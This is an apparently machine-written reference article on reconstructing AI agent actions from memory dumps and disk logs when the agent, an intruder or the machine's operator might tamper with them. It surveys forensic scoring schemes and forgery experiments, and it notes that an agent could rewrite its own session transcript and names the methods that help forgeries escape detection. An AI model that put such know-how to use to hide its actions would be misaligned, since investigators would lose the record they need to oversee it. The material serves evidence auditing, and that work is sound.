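# Memory Evidence and Disk Logs for Reconstructing AI Agent Actions When the Operator Controls the Machine

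## Working memory, log files and who controls them

Digital forensics is the recovery and examination of data from computers for use as evidence. For a long time it dealt almost entirely with disks and other storage. *Memory forensics* (Case and Richard, 2016) dates the first rudimentary tools for examining a computer's working memory to around 2004. Investigators have recently begun to apply both approaches to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model, running in a loop, decides on actions that other programs carry out. Agents can run commands, delete files and send data to outside services, so people sometimes need to find out afterwards what an agent did. The record is usually in log files, which the agent's operator (the party that owns or administers the machines it runs on) can edit. Working memory is a second source and has a reputation for being harder to falsify.

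### Memory, disk and logs

Working memory, or RAM, holds running programs and the data they are using. It is faster than a disk but, unlike a disk, loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A log file is an ordinary file on disk to which a program adds a line when certain events happen, such as a login or an error. It contains only what someone decided in advance to record, and a program with permission to add to the file can usually rewrite it too.

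Memory is less selective than log files, because a program has to have data in memory to work on it, whether or not anyone wanted a record. Case and Richard list running processes (programs in execution), network connections, fragments of chat messages and the keys to encrypted drives among the things an investigator loses by cutting the power. A file encrypted on disk and in transit over the network is still readable in memory while a program uses it. Some software is also designed to leave little on disk. Vömel and Freiling (2011), in *A Survey of Main Memory Acquisition and Analysis Techniques*, give the examples of web browsers' private mode and malicious programs that exist only in memory.

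The operating system hands out memory in small blocks called pages, commonly 4 kilobytes each on the Windows machines that Vömel and Freiling describe. Every process gets a private address space, which other processes cannot normally read, and the operating system keeps page tables that translate a process's addresses into physical locations. An analyst needs these tables to work out which pages in a memory dump, a file holding a copy of RAM, belong to which process. The tables come from the same dump, and Case and Richard point out that analysis tools have no second source to check them against, so a damaged table can make one process's data appear to belong to another. They describe accidental damage, but deliberate changes to the tables could have the same effect.

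Data in memory can also end up on disk. When RAM runs short, the operating system moves pages of memory to a swap file on disk and reads them back when a program needs them. Most of these pages belong to user programs and can contain command lines, web browsing and email. A dump of RAM alone can therefore miss recent activity.

### Layers of control

A computer system is organized in layers. Applications, including an agent program, are at the top. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is below them and allocates memory and handles every request to read a file or open a network connection. On many servers, a hypervisor below the kernel runs virtual machines and can read, pause or change them from outside. The hardware and its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, are at the bottom.

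Whoever controls a lower layer can give false information to everything that runs above it. *SubVirt* (King, Chen and colleagues, 2006) demonstrated this with malicious software that installs a hypervisor underneath an operating system already in use. This works because each layer gets its information about the machine from the layer beneath. An application has no direct access to physical memory, only to what the kernel presents, and a kernel inside a virtual machine has access only to the virtual hardware that the hypervisor presents.

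Rootkits, the tools intruders use to hide their presence, have gradually moved down through these layers. According to King and colleagues, early rootkits replaced programs such as `ps`, which lists running processes, with versions that left some processes out. Detection software running at the same level caught them easily. Rootkit developers then moved into the kernel and altered its internal lists, and developers of detection software moved there too. With both sides in the kernel, neither has a built-in advantage. SubVirt went one layer lower, using a hypervisor that could record keystrokes and network packets, capture text before an application encrypted it, and modify data inside the running system. On many machines, an attacker needed only administrator rights to install it, because those rights are enough to change what the computer loads at startup.

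Even hardware can produce a false copy of memory. One early method used an expansion card that read RAM directly, without asking the operating system, and investigators expected the copy to be accurate. Vömel and Freiling report that in 2007 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed that she could reprogram a chip on the main board so that such a card read something different from what was actually in memory.

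An attacker who controls the hypervisor still faces a practical limit on deception. The hypervisor handles disk blocks, packets and memory pages, while the software inside the virtual machine works with files, connections and variables. This mismatch is usually called the semantic gap. The attacker can bridge it by reading the guest system's own tables, but changing bytes so that the result still makes sense is much harder than just changing them.

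### What a cryptographic hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash or digest, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the input almost certainly changes the digest, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to create two inputs with the same digest. An examiner can therefore check a disk copy by computing its digest when the copy is made and again a year later from the file in the evidence store. If the two digests match, the file has not changed.

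A matching hash shows only that the data has not changed since the original hash was generated. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), the US government standard for hash functions, describes digests as a way to detect such changes. SWGDE's *Data Integrity Within Computer Forensics*, guidance from a working group of practitioners, calls for a hash when the examiner makes the copy and another before analysis, and allows for a third at the end. Because all of these hashes are generated at or after copying, they do not reveal whether someone edited the log earlier.

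A disputed case in India shows why the period before a seizure matters. Arsenal Consulting, a digital forensics firm engaged by the defence, examined a laptop that police had taken from the activist Rona Wilson. According to The Wire, the firm reported that an attacker had access to the machine for at least 22 months before the police raid and planted at least ten incriminating letters on it. The National Investigation Agency, which took over the case, rejects the finding, according to ThePrint's *Bhima Koregaon suspect's laptop was hacked to plant evidence, US firm claims*. A hash computed at the seizure would match whether or not the letters were planted, because any planting happened before the hash was computed.

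A hash is even less useful for verifying a copy of memory. An examiner who doubts a copy of a seized disk can copy the disk again and compare, but the RAM of a running machine has already changed by the time the first copy is complete. Cloud computing adds a further difficulty. Investigators can normally check a hash with several independent tools, but *Calm Before the Storm* (2014) points out that for data still in a cloud they have only the provider's own implementation. If the provider is under suspicion, the hash is only the suspect's claim until the investigator has a copy to hash independently.

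### Where one agent action leaves traces

Suppose a user asks an agent on a company laptop to send a spreadsheet to a web service. The agent program sends the request and the conversation so far to the server where the language model runs. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, which here includes the file's path and the address to send it to. The agent program passes the call to the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the agent program stops. *AgentBound* (2025) describes the loop for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools.

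On the laptop, the agent program's memory holds the conversation, the call and the result, at least for a while. A local tool usually runs as a separate process, and the two programs exchange messages through a pipe or similar channel, whose buffers are also in memory. *With or Without Logs* (Satter, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) identifies all of these as places where MCP messages may survive. The paper examines memory because logs of agent activity may be incomplete, switched off or deliberately removed.

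A tool call shows what the agent requested, which is not always what happened. *MCPShield* (2026) notes that by default the agent program receives only the tool's reply, and the steps the tool took are visible only on the tool's side unless someone has set up separate auditing. If a tool sent the spreadsheet to two addresses but falsely reported sending it to one, the agent's memory and logs would both show only one address.

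The log files vary from product to product. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. It writes a transcript of each session, including tool calls and their results, into a hidden folder in the user's home directory. A separate runtime log goes into a temporary directory, and a cleanup routine deletes log files older than 24 hours. A tool call that appears in the log and is missing from the transcript may be a sign of tampering, but an investigator has to arrive before the cleanup does. OpenClaw does not permanently store the full text that it assembles for the model at each turn. (It does keep what its makers call "memory", but those are notes in files on disk and have nothing to do with RAM.)

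There are two more traces, at least one of them on someone else's machine. The model server received the conversation at least twice, the second time with the tool's result included. Who runs that server depends on the setup. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists several routes from an agent to a model, including the model's provider, a reseller that passes requests on to many providers, a private relay, and a model running on the laptop, which produces no outside traffic. The web service has the spreadsheet, and such services ordinarily log when a request arrived and from which network address.

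### Three possible tamperers

Whether any of these traces is trustworthy depends on who might have wanted to change it. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for a particular party to change a source of evidence without being found out.

The agent itself, with ordinary user rights, is the weakest of the three parties. Agents act with the privileges of the person who runs them, as Canale and Soulis stress, so an agent that can run commands can generally edit any file its user can edit. In a standard OpenClaw installation, those files include the transcript of the agent's own session. The agent cannot change the kernel without first exploiting a flaw.

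An intruder with administrator rights can do more. Older versions of Linux, Mac OS X and Windows gave administrators a built-in way to read and write physical memory, and Case and Richard name a rootkit, Phalanx2, that used it. Modern systems have mostly removed this access, but an administrator can often still load code into the kernel or, as with SubVirt, run software beneath it. But the intruder is still an outsider who may not control other machines, and the owner may notice something and start collecting evidence at any time.

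An operator who owns the machine has no such worry. The operator chooses the hardware and the hypervisor, decides what the software logs and for how long, and may also make the memory dump and hand it over. The operator also has time, and could run the agent again under conditions where it behaves better, then supply a dump of the second run.

| Trace | Agent with user rights | Intruder with administrator rights | Operator who owns the machine |
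|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the agent program and of local tools | Partly: it can stop the programs, and some systems let it write to their memory | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts and logs on the machine | Yes, wherever its user can write | Yes | Yes |
| Records on the model server | No | Only by breaking in there too | Only if the operator also runs the model |
| Records at the receiving service | Only what its account there allows | Only what stolen accounts allow, or by breaking in there too | Only what its accounts there allow, unless it also runs the service |

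Memory has an advantage over log files only in the table's first column. The administrator and the operator can reach both, though access to memory does not mean they can forge it convincingly. The last two rows may contain an independent source, a record that the party under investigation neither produced nor could alter. If an AI company runs its own agent on its own model, the third row no longer provides such a source.

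Research on memory evidence has mostly considered threats from outsiders. Satter and colleagues consider a person who manipulates the agent through its instructions, a malicious tool server, and malware that removes traces from disk. They exclude cases where the kernel or the copying process is compromised, because nobody could then trust the contents of memory, but an operator controls both from the start.

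### The order of volatility

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a best-practice document from the internet standards community, tells investigators to collect evidence from the most volatile to the least. This well-known advice can look like an argument for trusting memory more. The document's example order starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and the tables of running processes and network routes. It then lists temporary file systems, disk, remote logging and monitoring data, the physical configuration of the network, and archival media such as backups.

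This order is for deciding what to collect first, because the contents of memory may be gone in minutes, while a backup tape will still be there next week. It makes no sense as a ranking of trust, because it places remote logs below the suspect machine's disk, even though an intruder on that machine may be unable to alter those logs, and it places a backup made before the incident last.

Brezinski and Killalea do not treat memory as especially trustworthy. They tell investigators not to trust the programs on the system under examination and to bring their own on read-only media. They warn that a rootkit in the kernel may still keep those tools from showing the full state of the system. Their separate list of criteria for evidence to be usable in court includes authenticity, completeness and reliability, but not how quickly the evidence would have disappeared.

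Their guidelines address system administrators who are investigating an intrusion by somebody else. These administrators want the truth, own the machine and collect the evidence themselves. When an AI agent has done harm and its developer is under investigation, the machine's owner is the suspect. Does memory still deserve more trust than log files then, and what kinds of record could the owner not change without being detected?

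## Theories of what makes evidence hard to falsify

Investigators have no formula for how much to trust a digital record, but a few written schemes help them judge. The one that later authors build on combines how many independent sources agree with how hard each would be to tamper with. The schemes' designers mostly had an ordinary computer user or an outside intruder in mind.

### The C-Scale

Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, considered one line from a web server's log that recorded a break-in. The server's clock could be wrong, the attacker's address could belong to a relay, and an intruder who could run commands on the server could have written the line himself. Casey saw no way to combine these uncertainties into one figure, so he proposed that examiners rate evidence on a seven-level scale, now known as the C-Scale.

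| Level | Condition | Verbal label | Casey's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | The evidence contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect | Files that seemed to be a suspect's own, but that a website's script could have created |
| C1 | The evidence is highly questionable | Highly uncertain | A log with missing entries or signs of tampering |
| C2 | There is one source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain | E-mail headers or an ordinary system log, with nothing to support them |
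| C3 | Tampering is harder, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or there are unexplained inconsistencies | Possible | An intrusion from one country, followed by a connection from another |
| C4 | The evidence has protection against tampering, or several independent sources without protection agree | Probable | Two kinds of log that link an attack on a website to the same apartment |
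| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties such as clock error | Almost certain | Network address, user account and telephone data that lead to one house, with monitoring that shows criminal traffic coming from it |
| C6 | The evidence is tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain | None existed in 2002 |

An ordinary system log rates C2 because it is easy to add false entries. On the Unix systems Casey describes, any user could usually send the logging service a line with an invented date, even without permission to write to the log file. The forger could control everything in the line except the machine's name. Login records rate C3 because changing them requires administrator rights. An entry with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, rates C4 without any supporting source, but drops to C1 if the signed log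 shows signs of compromise.

In a 1995 murder case that Casey discusses, the suspect's alibi depended on when someone had last configured a network device. The device had no clock and took the time from a management computer, which the suspect fully controlled and investigators had failed to seize. Casey rates the recorded time C2. Nothing indicated tampering, but the suspect could easily have falsified the time.

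The levels describe data, so people can still draw the wrong conclusion from data with a respectable level. In a harassment case, logon records rated C3 seemed to show that the main suspect had been connected for more than five days. The system had failed to record his logout, and a different log implicated somebody else.

*Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025) rewords the scale so that every level is relative to a hypothesis. The same log could then be strong evidence under the hypothesis that an agent sent a file and highly questionable evidence under the hypothesis that it did not. In *‘On Expert Testimony’*, Casey asks expert witnesses to evaluate evidence in light of at least two competing claims, and the new wording brings the scale closer to that. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism*, object that a similar scale by Graeme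 Horsman has the expert give a direct opinion on whether something happened, which is for the court to decide. The same objection could be made against the original labels, such as "probable".

In 2002, a source could reach C4 through either protection or agreement with other sources. The revised wording appears to require both, in which case a single source can no longer reach C4 on its own. C6 now includes "tamper evident" sources, which it may be possible to change but not without detection. The scale is still in use, and AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha combine it with Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for updating a probability as evidence comes in, in *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*.

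How hard evidence is to falsify depends heavily on whether its sources are independent. Casey gives an example in which traces of memory corroborate a log. Microsoft's web server generally started a new log each day, which left the previous day's file exposed, and intruders returned soon after the changeover to overwrite it. The swap file could still contain the server's recent queries, and Casey considers that enough to raise the certainty of the log entries to C4 or C5. That is reasonable when an intruder has overlooked the swap file, but an operator who owns the server can change the log, the swap file and the memory, so agreement among them adds much less.

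### Seven factors that make tampering easier or harder

To use the C-Scale, an examiner has to know which sources are hard to tamper with. In *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024) tried to make that judgement explicit and identified seven factors.

The first is visibility, meaning whether the user can see the source. Google Chrome keeps its preferences in a hidden folder, but users can view and change them in the browser's settings, so they count as visible. Firefox can display its cache but offers no way to edit it, and Vanini and colleagues count the cache as not visible.

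Permissions are a separate factor, and the examiner has to assess them for each user. The owner of a home computer running Windows is often its administrator, so the only obstacle to changing a protected file is a prompt with an "Allow" button, which is scored the same as no obstacle. If there are signs that someone exploited a flaw to gain extra rights, the examiner should treat previously inaccessible files as accessible.

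Changing data on a disk requires software, so the difficulty of falsifying evidence depends partly on whether the machine has a suitable editing tool. Windows comes with an editor for the registry, its central database of settings, but its viewer for event logs can only read and clear them. An available tool may still be unable to make the necessary change. For example, the registry editor can alter a value but gives no access to the time at which Windows last modified the entry. Signs of access also matter, such as a list of recent files indicating that someone opened the evidence source with an editing program.

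The remaining factors concern the data itself. Encryption helps only if the forger can't get the key, and the desktop version of the messaging app Signal keeps its key in a file on the same computer. An undocumented binary format is harder to edit than plain text. Organization is perhaps the least intuitive factor, because well-organized data is easier to falsify. A short script can change the dates in the headers of any number of photographs, while removing a watermark from the pictures takes manual work or much more computing power.

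Each factor has several categories, and each category is scored from 1 (tampering is a minor concern) to 3 (tampering is a serious concern). Vanini and colleagues borrowed this approach from security risk assessment. They do not add the scores up, because they have no data on the relative importance of the factors and a 3 for visibility is not equivalent to a 3 for permissions. The scores are for spotting particular weaknesses and comparing sources. In the version published in December 2025, they describe their subject as "relative" tamper resistance.

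Another reason not to add the scores is that a total would hide a barrier the tamperer cannot get past, which is enough to protect a source even if every other factor scores 3. Sunde and Franqueira (2023), in *Adding transparency to uncertainty*, rate a source and its information separately and keep the lower rating. That rule makes sense for credibility, where one serious flaw is enough to cast doubt on the evidence, but it would not help here because protection against tampering depends on the strongest barrier.

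### The same file at home and at work

Vanini and colleagues apply the scheme to a common task, working out when someone plugged a USB device into a Windows computer. Windows records the event in several places, including a plain-text setup log, a registry key for USB storage and the event logs. The table gives their scores for a home computer and then for a corporate computer whose user has limited rights.

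| Factor | Setup log: home, corporate | USB registry key: home, corporate | Event logs: home, corporate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Permissions | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Editing software | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Signs of access | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Encryption | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Format | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Organization | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

On the home computer, the event logs are the hardest of these sources to tamper with, mainly because Windows has no built-in tool for editing them. If the recorded times conflicted, Vanini and colleagues would give the event logs priority, other things being equal. On the corporate computer, the event logs lose that advantage. The registry key has the same scores as the event logs, and the setup log scores worse only on format. The corporate setup log, a plain-text file, even scores better on visibility and permissions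 than the home computer's event logs.

The files are the same in both cases, and the scores differ mostly because of what the user is allowed to do. Some of the difference comes from the software. The corporate setup log's score of 1 for editing tools must be for a locked-down machine, since Windows normally comes with a text editor. The corporate scores apply only to that employee. The company's administrators can open and change these files much as the home user can, so if the company itself were under investigation, the examiner would have to use something like the home scores.

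The tools installed on a machine can also affect which of two records of the same fact is more trustworthy. Windows keeps two creation times for a file in the same file system table. A program called Timestomp can change only one of them, so on a machine where it is installed, the other is more trustworthy.

Vanini and colleagues say they deliberately kept the tables simple, to improve mainstream investigations that do not involve highly advanced attackers. For more capable attackers, they expect to need finer scores and perhaps several rounds of assessment, because the records an examiner uses to establish which software was present may be false. Their examples leave out outside sources such as network server logs, which they acknowledge are important.

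*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (Vanini, Gruber et al., 2025) distinguishes live tampering, on a running system, from dead tampering, in which the perpetrator controls every bit. Live tampering creates new traces, such as a record that an editing program ran, and removing those creates more. Based on a study of ten students, the paper suggests other obstacles, including built-in integrity checks and a record's position in the layers of software. An operator can avoid many of the traces of live tampering by shutting down a virtual machine and editing its disk from outside, because the editing program then never runs on the system that investigators examine.

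### A formal model of tampering

These scores indicate how easy tampering would be but not whether it took place. Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh (2026), in *Reasoning about artefact tampering*, tackle that problem with symbolic logic. In their model a computer system is a set of variables, and an action changes the values of some of them. Certain programs act as observers, which means that they have access to some of the variables and write records about them. The investigator has only these records. If *A* is the set of all records before an action *X*, and *A′* is the set afterwards, the visibility of *X* is whatever the action added:

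*δX = A′ − A*

An investigator can't see an action in the stored data if it added nothing there. Neale and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic door lock that keeps a text log and a small database. The lock tracks the door's angle but doesn't record it, so swinging the open door leaves no evidence. Walking through the door in the normal way adds four lines to the log, for unlocking, opening, closing and locking.

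Suppose someone takes a further action, *T*, to destroy the evidence of *X*. The destruction is complete if no element of *δX* remains, and invisible if *T* adds no records of its own. Deleting all four lines would be complete, but it would be visible if it required the lock's administrator mode, which leaves entries in both the log and the database. Destruction can be complete or incomplete and visible or invisible, and each of the four combinations leaves the investigator with different evidence.

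| | All records of the act are gone | Some records of the act remain |
|---|---|---|
| The tampering left no record | Nothing to find | Part of the act's usual trail |
| The tampering left a record | Traces of the tampering | Traces of the tampering and part of the act's usual trail |

Neale and colleagues deduce from this that an investigator cannot identify destruction from the records if it is both invisible and complete. They later add that an investigator who knows roughly how many records to expect could notice that there are too few, which might soften this conclusion. They also suspect that few people could manage such destruction on Windows or macOS, where a great many programs keep records. It may be more feasible on simple devices.

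They extend the model to 14 types of tampering, including switching off an observer before the act and counterfeiting records of events that never happened. To recognize these, an investigator can also look for malformed records, events in an implausible context, and signs of a known disguise such as encryption. In one of their examples, missing transaction numbers in a financial application's database reveal that someone deleted transactions without renumbering the rest. Another transaction's description appears blank because someone inserted a zero byte, which stops the database software from displaying the text. Opening the file in an editor that displays raw bytes reveals part of it.

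The deduction is sound within the model but hard to apply, because a full analysis would require listing every variable and possible action, which is impractical even for simple systems. Neale and colleagues propose a shortcut in which an expert lists features that an untouched system should have, and a program reports tampering if too few are present. They have not yet tested it on real cases, and it gives every feature the same weight.

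If all the observers run on the operator's machines, the model does not rule out destruction that is both invisible and complete. If a web service also received the data and kept a record, the destruction is incomplete unless the operator gets that record changed too.

### An agent's log and memory compared

The next table scores two traces of one tool call on the seven factors. The scores are this reference's own, not those of Vanini and colleagues, and are estimates where their printed examples give no score for a category. One trace is a plain-text log in the folder of the agent's user. The other is the call in readable form in the memory of the running agent program. The computer is an ordinary one whose operating system stops the commands an agent runs from reading or changing the agent program's memory. Neither trace shows signs of editing.

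| Factor | Log, any of the three tamperers | Memory, agent with user rights | Memory, intruder with administrator rights | Memory, operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Permissions | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Editing software | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Signs of access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encryption | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Format | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Organization | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The log scores the same against every tamperer because even the weakest can open and rewrite it. Against the agent, memory scores better than the log on five factors, and permissions alone would be enough to protect it because the agent cannot write to that memory. An intruder with administrator rights can, but he still has to bring a tool and work out how a program he did not write arranges its data, so memory still scores better on four factors.

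When the operator is the forger, memory's advantage over disk logs comes down to how the data is organized. Operators often develop the agent themselves, so they know its data format and can build a tool to change the data. They would still have to find every copy of the call in memory and change them all consistently, which could be difficult. Vanini, Gruber and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments on forging evidence that tampering may be harder than people expect.

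The 1 for signs of access in the operator's column is also weaker evidence than it appears. It means the examiner found no trace of editing, but the operator controls the places where such a trace would be. An intruder with administrator rights can remove traces too, though perhaps less thoroughly.

Memory's remaining advantage over disk logs also assumes that the operator edits an existing trace. The seven factors describe how hard a source is to change, but an operator who supplies a memory dump from a second, better-behaved run does not need to change anything. The program itself produces every copy of the call in the right format and place, so the new log will also agree with the new memory. An examiner could detect the substitution only from something the second run failed to reproduce, such as a plausible time or a matching record elsewhere.

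On Casey's original scale, the agent's log alone would be at C2. If only the agent is suspected of tampering, a matching tool call in memory could raise the log to C4, because the agent could not have altered the memory. If the operator is the suspect, the match leaves the log at C2, since the operator could have produced both traces. A matching entry in the logs of a web service that the operator does not control could raise it to C4.

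## Experiments in forging disk and memory images

The scores in the last table are judgements, but researchers can also test how hard forgery is by having people try it. A group at Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) in Germany has done this several times, first with disks and then with memory. In the talk *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments*, Schneider explained that researchers study forgery under controlled conditions because nobody would notice a good forgery in a real case.

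The experiments all have much the same design. Forgers receive a copy of a computer's disk or memory and alter it to fit a false story. The researchers mix these forgeries with originals, which are copied from machines where the story is true. Analysts then receive copies from the mixture and decide whether each is original or forged.

### Adding evidence to a disk

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) gave graduate students a copy of a Linux computer's disk. The students had to make it look as if somebody had visited a particular website during a particular period and downloaded pictures from it. They could use any tool and change any bit. The same students later worked as analysts, knowing that each copy they received was as likely to be a forgery as an original.

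Thirteen students each forged a disk, taking an average of 532 minutes, or almost nine hours. Eleven then analyzed one copy each. They detected all six forgeries and recognized four of the five originals.

A long enough search of any real computer will turn up something hard to explain, and in the fifth original it was log entries showing that the computer had stopped synchronizing its clock. The analyst decided that this could not happen on an untouched machine. Hösch said in the 2018 talk *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?* that the researchers never found out why the entries were there but were sure that tampering was not the cause.

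Log files were also the best clue to the actual forgeries, and some forgers had left their own scripts on the disk. One student deleted log files and planted traps for the analyst, and that copy took longer to analyse than any other. The analyst found the tampering fairly obvious but had trouble proving it. That might be enough for an operator who only needs to prevent a firm conclusion.

In another round, the students could not touch the disk themselves and had to write a program, which the researchers ran on the computer with administrator rights. Analysts classified all six copies from this round correctly. Freiling and Hösch found that consistent forgeries take more effort when the forger has less control over the evidence. An operator has at least as much control as the students who could change any bit.

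### Adding evidence to memory

Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020) repeated the experiment with memory dumps in *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard*. In their scenario, police suspect a man of running a website that sells drugs and copy his laptop's memory. A power failure then locks the laptop's encrypted disk, leaving the dump as the only evidence. The students received a dump from a laptop that had never connected to the website's server. They had to plant signs of a connection and of administrative commands sent over it.

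Twenty-three students forged a memory image, taking 927 minutes on average, 74% longer than the disk forgers. Their background may explain part of the difference, since nearly all of these students had taken a course with a long section on disks and file systems, but none had any experience of memory forensics.

Seventeen of the forgers edited the dump they had received, mostly by changing existing entries in the command history, process list and network connections. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling call this "Manual-Fix". Ten of the seventeen also scattered passwords, keys or commands around unused parts of the dump, where a text search might find them ("Manual-Fix++"). The other six forgers set up a similar computer, dumped its memory and then corrected the details that did not fit, such as addresses and times ("Simulate-and-Sweep").

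Editing by hand usually failed because the forger changed one record of an event and missed another. Analysts noticed duplicate commands, conflicting times and, in one dump, a connection with its source and destination ports reversed. They dismissed much of the scattered data because nothing around it explained why it was there.

The simulated dumps looked very consistent, especially in their network and user activity. Analysts caught some through mismatched times and others through differences between the replica and the suspect's laptop. One student had made the dump with the virtual machine's built-in tools, so it lacked traces of the copying program that the police had supposedly used.

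Twenty-two students each analysed one dump. They correctly identified all 12 originals but only 8 of the 10 forgeries. One of the missed forgeries was a simulated dump and the other was of the "Manual-Fix++" kind. Both forgers had spent more time on their work than the other students. The analysts they fooled may not have been the strongest. One had skipped the introductory course. The other had never tried forging a dump and spent only an hour on the analysis.

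Forging memory therefore took longer than forging a disk. It also seemed to succeed more often, but the sample is too small to establish this. Students examined 16 forgeries across the disk experiment's main round and the memory experiment, and missed two, both memory dumps. If the medium made no difference, the two missed forgeries would still both be memory dumps 37.5% of the time, because 45 of the 120 possible pairs consist of two memory dumps.

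### A contest for professionals

The researchers then gave the dumps to a more experienced group. In April 2019, 15 teams with 66 members took part in an evening contest at DFRWS EU, a digital forensics conference. FAU's *Welcome to the DFRWS EU 2019 Forensic Rodeo* extended the story by making the police officer who handled the evidence a personal enemy of the suspect. The teams had 105 minutes to classify up to 40 dumps, half of them forged.

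The published results cover five of the 15 teams. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling left out teams that started late, stopped early, classified too few dumps or were clearly guessing most of the time. The five teams recognized 84 of 92 originals and detected 75 of 91 forgeries. The 16 misses involved 14 different forgeries, one of which, a simulated dump, had also fooled a student.

These results have several weaknesses. One of the five teams still appeared to guess more and more as time ran out, which probably made forgeries look more convincing than they were. However, the contest website told teams at once whether each answer was correct, so they could learn from their mistakes. Examiners in real cases seldom get such feedback. Leaving out the worst guessers also improved the overall score.

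Performance varied widely even among the five teams. The winning team gave one wrong answer, a number it seems to have typed in as a test, so the other four made almost all the mistakes.

The timing data is of little use because the database recorded when a team last opened a dump, not when it first did, and some teams broke the rules by working on several dumps at once. It is also debatable how professional the contest was, and the session chair joked about professionalism at such events when Schneider later presented this research.

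### What a verdict of "original" is worth

With these figures, it is possible to calculate how much an examiner's opinion should change an investigator's mind. The contest teams gave a verdict of "original" for 84 of 92 originals (91.3%) and for 16 of 91 forgeries (17.6%). The verdict was therefore about 5.2 times as likely for an original as for a forgery:

*(84/92) ÷ (16/91) = 0.913 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 5.2*

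Under Bayes' rule, the investigator multiplies the prior odds that the dump is authentic by this number. If authenticity and forgery seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds rise from 1:1 to 5.2:1, a probability of about 84% that the dump is authentic.

Now suppose the dump comes from a company with a strong motive to falsify it, and the investigator thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is authentic. The odds of authenticity start at 1 to 9. When an examiner calls the dump an original, the odds rise to 5.2 to 9, or about 37%, so it is still more likely to be a forgery.

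A verdict of "forgery" was stronger evidence. Teams gave it to 75 of 91 forgeries and 8 of 92 originals, so it multiplies the odds of forgery by about 9.5.

The students' results with memory dumps give almost the same factor for a verdict of "original". The students gave that verdict for all 12 originals and 2 of the 10 forgeries, so the factor is 5 (100% divided by 20%). With so few dumps, the close agreement may be luck.

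The same calculation fails for the 2018 disks because no forgery passed as an original, which would make the factor infinite. Six forgeries are too few to justify that much confidence, since analysts who missed 39% of forgeries would still have a 5% chance of catching six in a row.

### Removing evidence

In the experiments described so far, the forgers had to add evidence of an event that never happened. An operator whose agent has done harm is more likely to want to remove evidence of a real one. *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) studied removal, though only on disks. Students received a disk from a computer that had visited a certain website, and had to remove the evidence of the visit without wiping the whole disk or making an analyst suspicious.

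The table shows the results of all seven experiments. The last column is the factor by which a verdict of "original" multiplies the odds of authenticity, calculated as above.

| Task and analysts | Originals recognized | Forgeries detected | Factor for "original" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to a disk, students | 4 of 5 | 6 of 6 | No forgery passed |
| Adding to a disk with a program, students | All | All (6 copies in total) | No forgery passed |
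| Adding to memory, students | 12 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 5.0 |
| Adding to memory, 2019 contest | 84 of 92 | 75 of 91 | 5.2 |
| Removing from a disk, students, first attempt | 12 of 12 | 20 of 31 | 2.8 |
| Removing from a disk, students, second attempt | 18 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 9.0 |
| Removing from a disk, 2021 contest | 30 of 47 | 34 of 54 | 1.7 |

The factor for removal ranges from 1.7 to 9.0, although the task was nearly the same each time. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues regard both student attempts as failed experiments. In the first, the instructions were ambiguous, and the researchers had to change the background story halfway through. In the second, they did not account for differences in skill and motivation, so a strong analyst might get a careless forger's work, or an analyst with no time might get a careful forger's.

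The 2021 contest fixed some of the earlier contest's problems by not telling teams whether their answers were correct and by deducting points for mistakes, but some teams still guessed. With a likelihood ratio of 1.7, a verdict of "original" would raise the probability that an image is original from 50% to only about 63%.

The contest results were the opposite of the students' earlier ones. Teams missed 37% of the forged disks in 2021 but only 18% of the forged memory dumps in 2019. This comparison is no more reliable than the students', because the tasks and rules differed. None of the seven experiments involved removing evidence from memory. The experiments suggest that forging memory takes longer than forging a disk, but not that a memory dump that passes examination is more likely to be authentic than a disk that passes.

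Schneider, Düsel and colleagues draw on the experiments to suggest why forgeries fail. They distinguish content from metadata, which is the timestamps, pointers and similar information that a computer keeps about content. Changing text is fairly easy. But if the forger also has to change metadata, each correction tends to create another inconsistency, and the researchers suspect that a perfect forgery may then be impossible.

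Experienced examiners disagree about whether a perfect forgery is possible. The researchers interviewed the two best teams from the 2021 contest, and one thought it was impossible while the other thought it was possible with enough effort. The teams also disagreed about whether tampering is easier on a running computer or on a copy.

### Tampering on a running computer

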